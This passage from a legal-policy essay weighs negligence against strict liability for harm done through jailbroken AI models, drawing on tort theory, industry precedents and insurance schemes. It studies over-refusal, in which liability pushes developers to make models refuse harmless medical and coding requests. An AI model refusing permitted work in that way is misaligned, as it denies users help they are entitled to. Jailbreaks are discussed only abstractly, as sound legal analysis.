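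The homeowner resembles the person on the ground, because a jailbroken agent endangers her far more than she endangers the developer. Two developers whose agents might each break into the other's systems are more like the pilots. Trout reports that another scholar, Lior, has used Fletcher's theory to argue for strict liability for AI. Trout applies the same reasoning to catastrophes caused by the most advanced models.

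It is hard to decide how unequal the risk has to be. If the $25 million of expected harm is spread evenly over 250 million people, each of them bears an average of ten cents a year, which is far less than drivers impose on one another and looks like an ordinary background risk. If a hundred companies release similar models, the average rises to ten dollars, and Fletcher's theory does not settle whether to count one model or the whole industry. Fletcher admits that such comparisons require judgment. Tilley (2022), in *Just Strict Liability*, complains that Fletcher never specifies how great the difference must be.

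Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, goes further and finds no compelling moral reason behind Fletcher's principle. He argues that it is overridden by how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from it. This is a better basis for the homeowner's claim than counting cents, because she could not have prevented the attack, while the developer chose to run the risk and earns money from it. The same considerations would count against a company that lost money to a jailbroken agent because it had ignored a security update, especially if it also used the model heavily.

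### Taking the bad luck with the good

Honoré (1999), in *Responsibility and Fault*, sets out a broader theory, often called outcome responsibility, in which people are responsible for an outcome if they intervened in the world and brought it about. People who act take on certain risks, so their responsibility may depend on luck rather than on fault or merit. This fits how companies talk about success. A developer will take some credit when a chemist uses its model to make a discovery nobody at the company foresaw, so it can't easily disown every unforeseen crime committed with it.

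But outcome responsibility can't determine who pays, because too many parties bear it. The criminal also intervened in the world, and so did the power company that connected its controls to the internet. Honoré treats legal liability as a further question. According to Tilley, he would impose strict liability only when the conduct carries a special risk of harm, and she thinks this leaves the line between special and ordinary risks as unclear as Fletcher did. His theory does explain why the developer would be wrong to tell the homeowner that her loss was none of its concern. The developer might owe her an explanation and help in tracing the criminal without having to pay for her house.

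### A fair share of the costs

Keating defends enterprise liability by arguing that those who profit from an activity should pay for the injuries it causes. He reasons that equals should share the burdens of a risky practice in proportion to its benefits. He adds that this is fair to the business because it imposes the risk for its own advantage and will normally still benefit overall if the risk was worth taking.

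Keating's argument depends on the size of the activity. When two strangers collide by chance, strict liability only moves a crushing loss from one unlucky person to another, and Keating thinks negligence is the better rule because it is as fair and costs less to run. But a company that fills millions of bottles can be certain that some will burst, predict roughly how many, and add the cost to the price. Keating thinks it is unreasonable for everyone else to enjoy cheap drinks while a few injured people bear the whole cost of the accidents.

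A developer whose model contributes to 25 frauds a year is like the bottler. But to cover the one-in-forty chance of a billion-dollar disaster, a developer that set aside $25 million a year would need 40 years to save enough, and the disaster could happen in the first year. Strict liability would then concentrate the loss on one company, much as the disaster concentrated it on the victims, unless the whole industry pooled the risk through insurance. So on Keating's reasoning, the case for strict liability is weakest for the rare catastrophes that worry many of its advocates most. It is also weak against a student who publishes a small model for free and has no customers to share the cost.

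Keating's argument has two further gaps. He is mainly concerned with physical injury, because people need their bodies intact to pursue almost any goal, but only $8 million of the $25 million in the earlier breakdown was physical harm. He must also explain why the harm from a crime is a cost of the developer's business and not just a cost of crime. In one of his examples, sailors come back drunk from shore leave and cause damage, and he thinks the Coast Guard should pay. But the Coast Guard employs its sailors and sends them ashore for its own purposes, whereas a developer doesn't employ the people who jailbreak its models and tries to keep them out.

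### Giving up control as the wrong

Unlike most defenders of strict liability, Tilley thinks the defendant did something wrong. She argues that people owe one another human attention, which lets them notice somebody in their path and change course. A person who hands a task over to something incapable of such attention has given up the chance to take care. On this view, a defendant who pleads that it had no control is admitting to the wrong. Her main example is dynamite, since nobody can call back an explosion that is heading for a bystander.

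Tilley applies this to AI using the case of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's sensors detected the woman, but its software did not classify her as a person because its programmers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Because the car had a human safety driver, Tilley would apply negligence. If Uber had left the driving entirely to the software, she would hold the company strictly liable.

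The theory does not fit jailbreaks neatly. Tilley puts liability on whoever uses the technology to replace their own attention, so if a customer's fully autonomous car hit someone, the customer would be liable, not the manufacturer. In the homeowner's case, the person using the agent was the criminal, who was giving it close attention. The homeowner could argue that the developer also replaced its own attention when it left automatic filters to turn away dangerous customers. On that argument, a developer whose staff checked suspicious requests before the model acted on them would be liable only for negligence. That distinction would be strange if the filters caught more attacks than the staff did.

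Tilley accepts a similar consequence for cars. On her view, an injury caused by a fully autonomous car would still result from giving up control, even if such cars became safer than human drivers. She would return to negligence only if the community had come to accept them as common. Someone who chooses the safer car hardly seems to wrong the few people it injures, although it may still be fair to make that person pay. Her theory also offers little help to victims of a stolen model. She concedes that it fits the mere storage of explosives imperfectly, and that a strict reading would leave those who store them liable only for fault.

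### The moral defence of fault

The opposing view is that strangers owe each other only a duty to take care. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, two leading defenders of the idea that tort law is about wrongs, admit in a passage quoted by Tilley that strict liability "does not fit" their account. They treat it as an exception for people who impose well-known, well-defined and substantial risks on others, and compare it to a private licensing scheme. Gardner's *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts* (2001) begins with a sharper objection from Alan Brudner, that under strict liability nobody has a right to act in ways that happen to injure someone else, even though every action carries a risk of doing so.

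Applied to the developer, the argument would be that the homeowner was entitled to have the developer take her safety as seriously as its own interests, and it did. Whether she then suffered a loss depended on a criminal's ingenuity. If the developer has to pay, what it owes no longer depends on how it treated her, and it becomes her insurer without either of them agreeing to it.

This argument is serious, and it would be decisive against strict liability for everything. It is less convincing against a rule that covers only a few dangerous capabilities and leaves everything else under negligence. Such a rule also would not forbid the developer to act. Keating describes payment as a condition of carrying on the activity rightfully, so a developer that pays has done nothing anyone can complain of. A company with large revenues can pay and carry on, but for a university laboratory that gives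 its model away, the condition may amount to a prohibition.

Keating also discusses Arthur Ripstein and Stephen Perry's objection that every accident involves more than one activity. A fraud may need a model, a telephone network, a bank and a criminal, so a rule that people must pay for the harm they cause does not settle which of them should pay. Ripstein and Perry conclude that only fault can settle it. Keating agrees that someone has to make a value judgment but denies that it has to be about fault. Courts already decide whether an injury arose in the course of a worker's employment, for example, without asking whether the employer was careless. A court could similarly ask whether the harm was typical of the model's dangerous ability. That would be easy to decide when an agent has broken into a power station, but Ripstein and Perry's objection is hard to answer when the model has written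 a persuasive e-mail that the criminal might have written almost as well alone.

### The farmer who did his best

Negligence law sometimes makes people pay for what they could not help, though defenders of fault sometimes write as if it never did. In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), the farmer Menlove had stacked his hay near the edge of his land. Neighbours warned him more than once that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. He did make a kind of chimney through the stack, which may have made things worse. The hay caught fire and destroyed Vaughan's cottages. Menlove's lawyers argued that he should not have to pay if he had honestly used his best judgment, however poor. The court rejected this argument and held him to the standard of a man of ordinary prudence.

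Someone who cannot meet that standard is liable for harm he could not have avoided by trying harder. Erdélyi and Erdélyi report that critics call this strict liability for people of below-average ability. They also list the usual justifications for the standard, including that a person's abilities make no difference to how his actions affect others. Vaughan lost his cottages whether his neighbour was foolish or lazy. Likewise, a start-up with three engineers and no security expert must meet the standard of a competent developer, and cannot defend itself by saying that its engineers did their best.

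So the law of negligence does not generally excuse people who are unable to meet its standard. The comparison is limited, though, because most farmers can meet the standard that Menlove failed to meet, whereas no developer can stop every jailbreak. Negligence is unfair in this way only to an unfortunate minority, while strict liability would be unfair to every careful developer. Still, both Menlove and the start-up could have avoided the risk earlier. Menlove could have stacked his hay somewhere else or listened to his neighbours, and the start-up could have left dangerous models to companies able to secure them.

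### The homeowner's lack of control

The homeowner had no say in what the developer built, whom it served or how it screened them, and she could not have stopped the criminal. If she loses her lawsuit, she pays for the damage to her house herself. Gardner calls private litigation zero-sum because injured people lose whatever protection defendants gain from a fault requirement. He thinks that concerns like Hart's should therefore count for less in a civil court than in a criminal one, where acquitting a defendant does not transfer the punishment to the victim.

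Gardner does not think the two sides are in exactly the same position. A court that dismisses the claim imposes no duty on the homeowner, so it is misleading to say it has held her liable. A defender of fault-based liability can add that courts need a better reason to move a loss than to leave it where it fell. That view is respectable, but it differs from the control objection, which holds that people should not have to bear what they could not have avoided. If that principle covers all losses, it protects the homeowner at least as well as the developer. If it covers only losses that courts impose, the developer has to explain why her lack of control should matter so much less than its own.

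Comparing how much control each side had favours the homeowner, but it would not favour a victim like the hospital that ignored a security update for a year. In some cases, such as that of the weather model with an ability nobody could have suspected, neither side will have had any real control. Fletcher thinks that such an excuse releases the defendant without cancelling the victim's right, and he suggests that these victims might have priority in a public insurance scheme.

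## Whether strict liability would chill beneficial deployment

If a developer keeps its model off the market because it expects to be held liable for jailbreaks, the doctors, programmers and teachers who would have used the model lose its benefits, and so do the people they would have helped with it. Premise (5) is true only if these losses are smaller than the gains from strict liability.

### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

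Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes a developer bear all the costs of its activity while it collects only some of the benefits, so the developer will do too little of it. The other benefits are externalised, meaning they go to people the developer cannot charge. For example, when an engineer uses a model to find a flaw in a bank's software, the developer collects a fee from the engineer but nothing from the bank's customers, who are also safer. Ramakrishnan thinks the objection is especially powerful for AI models with many uses, which he compares to computers and the internet.

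In the earlier example, a developer made $30 million a year before safety costs, spent $15 million on the "better" safeguards and still left $25 million in expected harm. Nobody else benefited from the model, so society was better off without it. The table adds benefits to other people, and courts in a negligence case are assumed to consider only safeguards.

| Benefit to others (invented figures, millions of dollars a year) | Value of release to society | Developer's net profit under negligence | Developer's net profit under strict liability |
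|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | +15 | −10 |
| 20 | +10 | +15 | −10 |
| 40 | +30 | +15 | −10 |

With $20 million in benefits to others, release would make society $10 million better off, but a strictly liable developer would still lose $10 million and so would not release the model. Under negligence, it would release the model in every row. Strict liability therefore prevents a worthwhile release once the benefit to others passes $10 million, while negligence allows a release that does more harm than good when the benefit is below that figure. Lord Justice Bramwell's view in *Powell v Fall*, that a machine should be suppressed if its earnings cannot cover the damage it causes, is right only for the first row.

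A negligence court that also considered whether releasing the model was reasonable could reach the right result in every row, but it would have to estimate the benefits to others. Those benefits are hard to measure for the same reason the developer cannot charge for them.

Hylton (2008), in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, uses externalised benefits to help explain why strict liability applies only in limited areas of the law. In his model, the choice of rule depends on how mutual the risks are, and on how far an activity's benefits, as well as its risks, go to others. The one-sided risk that jailbreaks pose to the homeowner favours strict liability, as in Fletcher's theory, but she may also benefit from models she has never paid for, which favours negligence.

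Courts have some experience weighing such benefits. *The Domain of Torts*, a Columbia Law Review article, argues that tort rules already differ according to whether an activity's benefit is private or public. A judge could count the $20 million as part of the activity's value to the community under the Second Restatement's test for abnormally dangerous activities, though not under the Third's.

The objection is strongest for models that do a lot of good but earn little. It does not show that strict liability would stop developers from releasing most models. If the developer's own profit before safety costs were $100 million, it would release the model under either rule. In the second row, if it could charge for half of the benefit to others, it would break even.

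### Refusing too often

A developer that releases its model still has to decide which requests the model should answer. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a question about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask want to avoid an accident, but a few may use the answer to hurt themselves. He argues that a developer that had to pay for every such injury might make its model refuse far more often than is desirable.

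Suppose a million answers about doses are worth $500,000 to the people who ask, earn the developer $20,000 and cause $100,000 in expected harm. Society gains $420,000, but a strictly liable developer loses $80,000 and does better by refusing. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing if a court found answering reasonable, so it would answer.

A rule limited to jailbreaks would have a similar effect. If a developer lets its model discuss dangerous doses with nurses but not with the general public, somebody could get the information by posing as a nurse. The developer could avoid liability for such deceptions by refusing nurses as well. Strict liability would also give it a reason to find a better way to identify nurses, but refusing everyone may be cheaper.

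The safeguards table can show the effect across a whole model. Moving from "better" to "strongest" costs $30 million and prevents only $5 million in harm. Suppose $27 million of that cost is the value of useful answers that honest users no longer get, and the developer bears only the other $3 million because its rivals' models refuse the same requests and few customers leave. If the developer makes $100 million before safety costs, adding the strongest safeguards raises its profit under strict liability from $60 million to $62 million but leaves society $25 million worse off. Under negligence, the same step would cut its profit from $85 million to $82 million, so it would stop at "better".

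Shavell showed that a strictly liable business takes the right amount of care if it bears the full cost of its precautions. But when an AI model refuses a request as a precaution, users bear much of the burden.

Developers might also avoid some groups of customers. Ramakrishnan points out that some people who use consumer chatbots have mental health problems, so selling to the public exposes a developer to more claims than selling equally profitable services to businesses. He acknowledges that a negligence rule reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it.

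Negligence does not remove developers' incentive to make models refuse requests either, because courts make mistakes and defending even a weak claim costs money. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges should sometimes dismiss claims early, by ruling that the developer had no duty or that no reasonable jury could find a breach. Anthropic already recognises the problem. Ramakrishnan quotes its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave and contrasts frank help with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability".

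If strict liability covered only dangerous capabilities, developers would have little reason to restrict answers to most medical questions, but they might still restrict help with programming and biology. For example, code that helps one person repair a system can help another attack it.

### Subsidies for the good a model does

Shavell, as quoted by Ramakrishnan, calls combining strict liability with subsidies "the right response in principle" to externalised benefits. Weil has proposed grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that benefit others. In the table's second row, a $20 million subsidy would turn the strictly liable developer's $10 million loss into a $10 million profit, equal to the gain to society.

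A subsidy for releasing the model would not make it answer more questions, though. The developer would get its $20 million whether or not the model discussed medicine, and would still lose $80,000 on every million answers about doses. To change that, the government would have to pay for those answers specifically, and work out similar payments for computer code, legal questions and everything else the model might wrongly refuse. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will enact such a detailed scheme, or that officials would have the expertise to run it. He concludes that courts should not impose strict liability on activities with large outside benefits until such a scheme exists.

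But negligence also amounts to a subsidy paid by victims. In every row of the table, it spares the developer from paying for $25 million in harm. That amount depends on the harm the model does, not on its benefits, so a more harmful model with no outside benefits could get a larger subsidy. A public subsidy would at least spread the cost among taxpayers instead of leaving it with the victims.

Ramakrishnan has the better argument about refusals, because negligence can excuse a particular answer that was worth giving. On whether to release a model at all, Shavell's combination is fairer to victims and could work better, but only if a government is willing to pay the subsidy and can roughly estimate the benefits.

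Weil also calls fears that liability will chill innovation "overstated", because he expects developers to pay for the harm and keep investing if AI is as promising as he thinks. This is convincing for a profitable developer deciding whether to stay in business, but less so for a developer that gives its model away. It also doesn't address refusals, since a company making billions of dollars can still save money by refusing to answer a question that earns it two cents.

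### Evidence from other industries

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, fears that tort law could bring the software industry's dynamism "to a dramatic halt". He observes that Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers and social media all developed with legal protection from liability. Software companies have had similar protection in practice, because they disclaim liability in their contracts and courts have rarely held them to a standard of care. However, legislators may protect technologies they already consider valuable, so these examples do not establish that the protection caused the success.

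*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s, using their spending on liability insurance to measure liability costs. At low and moderate levels, companies with higher liability costs spent more on research relative to their size. At the average level, liability raised this ratio by 15%, but at very high levels the effect was negative. One explanation is that moderate costs lead companies to design safer products, while very high costs make new products unprofitable. But the study was not an experiment, and inventive companies may make riskier products.

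Galasso and Luo (2017) found that liability had a similar positive effect on medical innovation. Their paper, *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied state laws that limited the liability of health care providers, using patents from 1985 to 2005, according to their summary *Physician liability and medical innovation*. An earlier version of the paper reports that inventors patented roughly 14% fewer medical instruments in states that capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering. The decline was greatest in the fields of medicine where malpractice claims were most common. Liability probably encourages innovation because doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make injuries less likely, which gives inventors a market.

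Hospitals that had to pay for a jailbroken agent's mistakes might look for a model that is harder to jailbreak. But that would be a benefit of making the customer liable, not the developer, and doctors are generally liable only for negligence.

#### Vaccines and light aircraft

Vaccines are the standard example of liability driving out a valuable product. They also have large benefits for people other than the recipient, since a vaccinated child is less likely to infect other children. Justice Scalia wrote in *Bruesewitz* that the makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough faced only nine lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales.

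In 1986 Congress restricted lawsuits against vaccine manufacturers and created a programme, funded by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without proof of fault. The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, writes that the protection "revitalized the vaccine marketplace". Research flourished, companies introduced several new vaccines and prices partly stabilised.

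The crisis fits Viscusi and Moore's finding about very high costs. But the manufacturers left even though comment k already offered them some protection, so the number of lawsuits and the uncertainty about their outcome may have mattered more than the formal rule. The crisis is evidence against exposing manufacturers to ruinous lawsuits, but since the remedy kept compensation for victims, the crisis does not support making the injured bear their own losses.

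Light aircraft are a less clear example. American manufacturers delivered about 18,000 in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, when Congress barred most lawsuits over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986, started again. But deliveries were still below 3,000 in 2000, which suggests liability was not the only cause of the decline. Recession, fuel prices and competition from used aircraft had also hurt sales.

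#### The supplier of a general-purpose material

The closest parallel to an AI developer is probably a chemical company. In the 1980s, DuPont supplied polymers for many purposes, including medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its product. Many patients then sued DuPont, which still had money. Makers of breast implants had similar trouble, and people sued their silicone suppliers too. Suppliers became reluctant to sell materials for any implants.

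Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose failures might have discouraged inventors anyway. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It also fell for American companies relative to foreign ones, which had better access to foreign suppliers. This makes it less likely that the decline came from patients losing interest in implants. Patenting of the polymers did not fall noticeably, even at DuPont, because implants were a small part of the suppliers' business.

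In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the medical implants. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but their estimate does not subtract the benefit of avoiding unsafe ones.

They suggest that the same thing could happen in AI, where many start-ups depend on large suppliers and could go bankrupt if a product caused serious harm. A developer might keep selling its model to accountants but refuse to supply a start-up that makes medical software. This would barely reduce the developer's revenue but might deprive patients of a useful product. Ramakrishnan makes a related point about insurance. California's highest court refused to hold manufacturers of non-defective components liable for other companies' finished products,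 partly because it doubted that they could insure against such unpredictable risks. He thinks that a model's many possible uses make its risks at least as hard to insure.

The comparison is limited because the developer of a hosted model can do much more to prevent harm than DuPont could do to make another company's jaw implant safer. Exempting DuPont from liability probably sacrificed little safety, but exempting the developer would remove a reason to prevent harm.

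#### Lawsuits against the makers themselves

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) studied 45 leading medical device companies between 1995 and 2020. While a company was defending a major set of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Other companies in that category also introduced fewer products. But the decline did not spread to other categories or affect patenting, and it ended soon after the lawsuits did. Devices introduced during or after the litigation were also safer.

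The delays may occur because claimants can use a redesign as evidence that the original product was defective, so lawyers advise companies to be careful about changing a product during a lawsuit. That would be worrying for AI, because a developer should fix a jailbreak as soon as it can. The problem might be smaller under a rule that did not require proof of a defect, since the victim would have less use for the evidence.

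These industries differ in how much they reveal about strict liability for AI.

| Evidence | Kind of liability | Similarity to a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Research by large manufacturers | Product liability, partly strict and partly close to negligence | Low, because they sell many kinds of ordinary product |
| Caps on damages against doctors | Malpractice, which normally requires fault | Low, because the users of the technology are liable |
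| Childhood vaccines | Product liability, with possible protection under comment k | Moderate, because much of the benefit goes to others |
| Light aircraft | Product liability, partly strict and partly close to negligence | Low, because the product has few uses |
| Implant materials | Product liability claims against suppliers | High, because one material has many uses |
| Lawsuits against device makers | Product liability, partly strict and partly close to negligence | Moderate, because companies can make later products safer |

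None of this evidence isolates the effect of a change from negligence to strict liability. It mainly concerns how much companies expected to pay and how uncertain they were about the amount. The people hurt in these cases were mostly users, who can stop buying a dangerous product, whereas jailbreaks usually hurt third parties. The safety gains from liability could therefore be larger for jailbreaks than for medical devices.

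The evidence supports the fear that liability will lead companies to abandon uses that bring in little revenue and expose them to large, unpredictable claims. For an AI developer, those uses might include medicine and computer security, where a good model could save lives. The evidence does not support the broader claim that liability generally stops innovation.

### Early signs in AI

There is little direct evidence about AI, and most of it is statements by companies and commentators. Ball quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who predicted that the development of the legal system would be the biggest limit on AI's power, because businesses cannot deploy AI systems unless somebody accepts legal responsibility for them.

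One anecdote comes from self-driving cars. BMW and Mercedes won German approval in 2024 for systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road, but in 2026 both paused the rollout and went back to systems that drivers must supervise. The companies blamed costs. In a Wall Street Journal column, *The Real AI Fear*, Kessler (2026) is convinced that the real reason was liability, since a court would probably blame the driver of a supervised car but the manufacturer of an unsupervised one. He may be right, but he offers no evidence from inside the companies.

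Better evidence may come from Europe, where the new product liability directive takes effect in December 2026. Researchers could compare which models developers release there and in the United States, and how often those models refuse the same requests. They would have to separate the directive's effects from those of other European rules on AI.

### Open weights and small developers

According to the subheading of Kahn's Fortune column, strict liability "could curtail open source AI development" and push AI companies into their customers' markets. The second risk is plausible if a developer has to pay for harm that its customers help to cause. Instead of supplying a start-up that makes medical software, the developer might make the software itself to control the product and keep all the revenue. Customers of its other services might not notice, but the start-up would lose its business.

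Externalised benefits matter most for open-weight models, because the developer often gives the model away. According to Ramakrishnan, these benefits include letting independent researchers examine the weights to study how a model works, letting users keep their data private, and reducing a few large companies' control over the technology. A model that can find software flaws might also help defenders more than attackers, although he calls that an open question.

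Suppose a university laboratory is deciding whether to publish a small model that would be worth $8 million a year to other people and cause $2 million a year in expected harm. Victims could trace a fifth of that harm to the model, so under strict liability the laboratory would expect to pay $400,000 a year. If publication would bring it only $100,000 a year in extra grants, it will keep the model to itself, and society will lose a net benefit of $6.1 million a year. The difficulty of tracing harm lowers expected liability, which might encourage a profitable company to publish its weights, but not by enough to persuade a laboratory that earns almost nothing from publishing.

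In the summer of 2026, more than 250 organisations joined Nvidia and Microsoft in signing a letter that defended open-weight models and asked for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. Slater (2026) reports on the letter in *Supporting Openness & Safety* and argues that safety rules often assume that one company controls what happens to its product. Open-weight models do not fit that assumption, and as Axios points out, responsibility is harder to divide when another business has built an agent on such a model. Slater also describes how open source developers in California persuaded lawmakers to change bills without abandoning the bills' safety goals, so legislatures can accommodate open models.

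Some writers oppose special treatment for open models. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) would hold them to the same standards as other models, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) compares the case for a general exemption to the discredited doctrine that charities need not pay for the harm they do. He argues that public benefits do not cancel the reasons for requiring due care.

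Choi's argument is a good answer to a laboratory that publishes a model without testing it, but it does not answer the objection to strict liability, because the laboratory in the example may have taken every reasonable precaution. Atkinson's exception might protect that laboratory, but perhaps not a small company that publishes its model's weights and hopes to sell support services later.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, says that frontier developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller businesses that build on their models but can do little to test or repair them. Strict liability for frontier developers could help these businesses, as long as the law stopped developers from passing the cost back to them by contract. It could also hurt them if developers raised their prices or refused to supply them, as the polymer companies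 refused to supply implant makers.

The institute proposes strict liability only for developers of the most powerful AI systems, and only when those systems cause catastrophic harm. The proposal would not apply to university laboratories, and it would give developers no new reason to refuse ordinary questions about medicine. But it would not help victims of smaller harms, such as 25 separate million-dollar frauds.

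## Rules between negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, developers would have to compensate the victims whom negligence law leaves out, but they might also withhold useful models and answers from the public. Premise (5) therefore depends partly on whether a milder rule could compensate the same victims without leading developers to withhold as much. Three jailbreaks, each of a different company's model, help to compare the options.

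- In the forum jailbreak, a thief copies a prompt from a website and uses it to steal $1 million. A cheap filter that other developers already run would have stopped it.
- In the expert jailbreak, a criminal spends months getting past the "better" safeguards and then steals $1 million.
- In the billion-dollar jailbreak, a criminal gets past the same safeguards and does $1 billion of damage to a power grid. The developer has only $300 million.

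The table assumes that all three models were worth releasing, that the law covers these kinds of loss, and that the victims can prove causation.

| Rule | Who pays for the forum jailbreak | Who pays for the expert jailbreak | Who pays for the billion-dollar jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Developer | Victim | Victims |
| Malfunction doctrine (a jury may infer fault from what the model did) | Developer, with less to prove | Usually the victim | Usually the victims |
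| Reversed burden (the developer must prove it was careful) | Developer | Victim, if the developer proves its care | Victims, if the developer proves its care |
| Safe harbour (no liability for a developer that meets a set standard) | Developer, if the standard requires the filter | Victim | Victims |
| Strict liability | Developer | Developer | Developer pays 300 million, victims bear 700 million |
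| Strict liability with a cap and compulsory insurance | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer and other developers, up to the cap |
| No-fault fund | Fund, which may reclaim the money from the developer | Fund | Fund, up to its limit |

### Inferring fault from what the model did

Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would amend negligence law. A claimant normally has to produce some evidence of breach, or the judge will end the case before a jury can decide it. Under the doctrine, proof that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way would be enough. The jury could then find the developer negligent without hearing an expert on the developer's safety work, but it would not have to. American courts already allow a similar inference when a product plainly malfunctions.

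One of Ramakrishnan's reasons is that victims may struggle to find an expert. Few people outside the companies understand frontier models well enough to testify, and many of those who do used to work for a developer. They may still own shares in it, or need its permission to study its models. Some scholars would rather make claimants search for evidence of fault, because the search exposes dangerous conduct. Ramakrishnan thinks it is arguably wrong to make someone with a good claim pay for that search for the benefit of everyone else.

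Ramakrishnan offers two definitions of a malfunction. A model might malfunction when it acts much as a person would and the conduct would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it, or when it violates a clear safety expectation held by its user or third parties. Read literally, both definitions cover a jailbroken agent that attacks a power station. But his main examples are models that encourage suicide or confirm a psychotic user's delusions. In those cases nobody has worked to defeat the safeguards, whereas a jailbroken model is doing what its user wanted.

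The justification for the doctrine also fits jailbreaks badly. Ramakrishnan defends the inference by arguing that an egregious malfunction is strong evidence of negligence: the developer either missed a serious risk that it should have found, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. But careful developers suffer jailbreaks too. Suppose one developer in four stops at "basic" and has 40 frauds a year of $1 million each, while the other three stop at "better" and have 25 each. Of the 115 frauds, 40 come from the careless developer. Learning that a fraud involved a jailbreak therefore raises the chance that its developer was careless from 25% to only about 35%, and a jury that inferred fault every time would be wrong in about two cases out of three.

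The details of a jailbreak can be much better evidence. If a prompt from a public website works on the first try, the developer has probably missed something that others would have caught, while months of expert effort suggest the opposite. A court could allow the inference only for jailbreaks that were public, took little effort, or were already blocked by rival developers. Victims of a jailbreak posted on a public forum would then not have to pay for an expert witness, but victims of one that took experts months to find would still get nothing.

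### Making the developer prove its care

Ramakrishnan also describes a stronger version, in which the judge tells the jury to find for the victim unless the developer proves that it was probably not negligent. This would make the most difference where the facts are uncertain and the developer knows them best.

For example, a victim who challenges the decision to release a model under ordinary negligence has to prove that the model's total benefit is below the break-even point of $40 million a year. If the burden is reversed, the developer, which has the sales figures and usage data, has to prove that the benefit is above that point. A reversed burden would therefore cover some of the releases that worry Weil, if courts are willing to consider release decisions at all. It would also encourage developers to test thoroughly and keep good records, since they would need the records to defend themselves.

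A developer that proves its case still pays nothing, so the victims of the expert jailbreak would normally lose. But some careful developers will fail to convince a jury. If that happened one time in five, a developer at "better" would pay about $5 million of the $25 million in residual harm each year. It would then have some incentive to refuse harmless requests, though a weaker one than under strict liability.

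The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would instead have made causation easier to prove while keeping fault as the basis of liability. The claimant would have had to prove fault, though the court could presume it if the defendant disobeyed an order to disclose evidence. Once fault was proved or presumed, the court would presume that it had influenced what the AI system did, as long as this was reasonably likely. The defendant could try to rebut that presumption.

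This presumption addresses the problem facing the 40 victims of the developer at "basic", each of whom could show only a three-in-eight chance that better safeguards would have prevented the fraud. But the developer could rebut it with the same statistics, which imply a five-in-eight chance that the fraud would have happened anyway. The directive would have been most useful against a developer that had kept no records and so had no such figures. It would not have helped the victims of a careful developer, because the presumption depends on fault and there would have been none.

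The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. European victims must rely on the new product liability directive and each country's own rules on fault.

### Safe harbours

Under a safe harbour, a developer that meets a standard set in advance knows it will not be liable, so it has less reason to make its model refuse harmless requests as a precaution. The standard could be something like FAR.AI's list of defences that several developers already run.

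The weakness of a safe harbour is that its standard can become outdated. If officials wrote the standard before the cheap filter existed, the developer in the forum jailbreak could leave the filter out and owe nothing, even though a jury would have found the developer careless. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that defences improve so quickly that a standard revised every two years would fall far behind. A safer rule than full protection would presume that a developer who met the standard had taken care, unless the victim showed that the standard was obsolete.

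Some American proposals would protect developers even when they had been negligent. A bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis, reported by NBC News, covers AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. It would require transparency from developers and shield them from civil liability unless they acted recklessly or engaged in wilful misconduct. A federal policy framework summarised by The Fulcrum goes further for jailbreaks, since under it developers "should not be held responsible when a third party misuses their tools". Read literally, that would leave even the victim of the forum jailbreak without a claim. The Institute for Law & AI, by contrast, warned in a letter to senators that existing law would already do too little to deter the criminal misuse of AI.

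### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Neither these versions of negligence nor plain strict liability helps when the damage exceeds the developer's assets. The usual model for solving that problem is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because companies would not build nuclear power stations if a single accident could ruin them.

Under the US Price-Anderson Act, the operator of a large nuclear reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every such operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The two layers total around $16 billion, and the Act caps liability at that amount. If damages exceed the cap, Congress has promised only to consider further action. For the most serious accidents, operators must give up the defence that they were careful, so their liability is strict in practice. In 2024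 Congress extended the Act to 2065.

Trout similarly proposes a cap and compulsory insurance for frontier AI. He expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and advise them on preventing losses.

In the running example, such a scheme could pay the victims and still fail to make the model safer. Suppose each of ten developers must buy $500 million of cover and contribute up to $50 million if a disaster costs more than that. Victims of the billion-dollar jailbreak would then receive the full amount. Suppose also that the insurer knows the risks and charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The annual chance of the disaster is 4% with the basic safeguards and 2.5% with the better ones.

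| Safeguards (invented figures, millions of dollars a year) | Cost of safeguards | Premium for 500 million of cover | Expected contribution to its own disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
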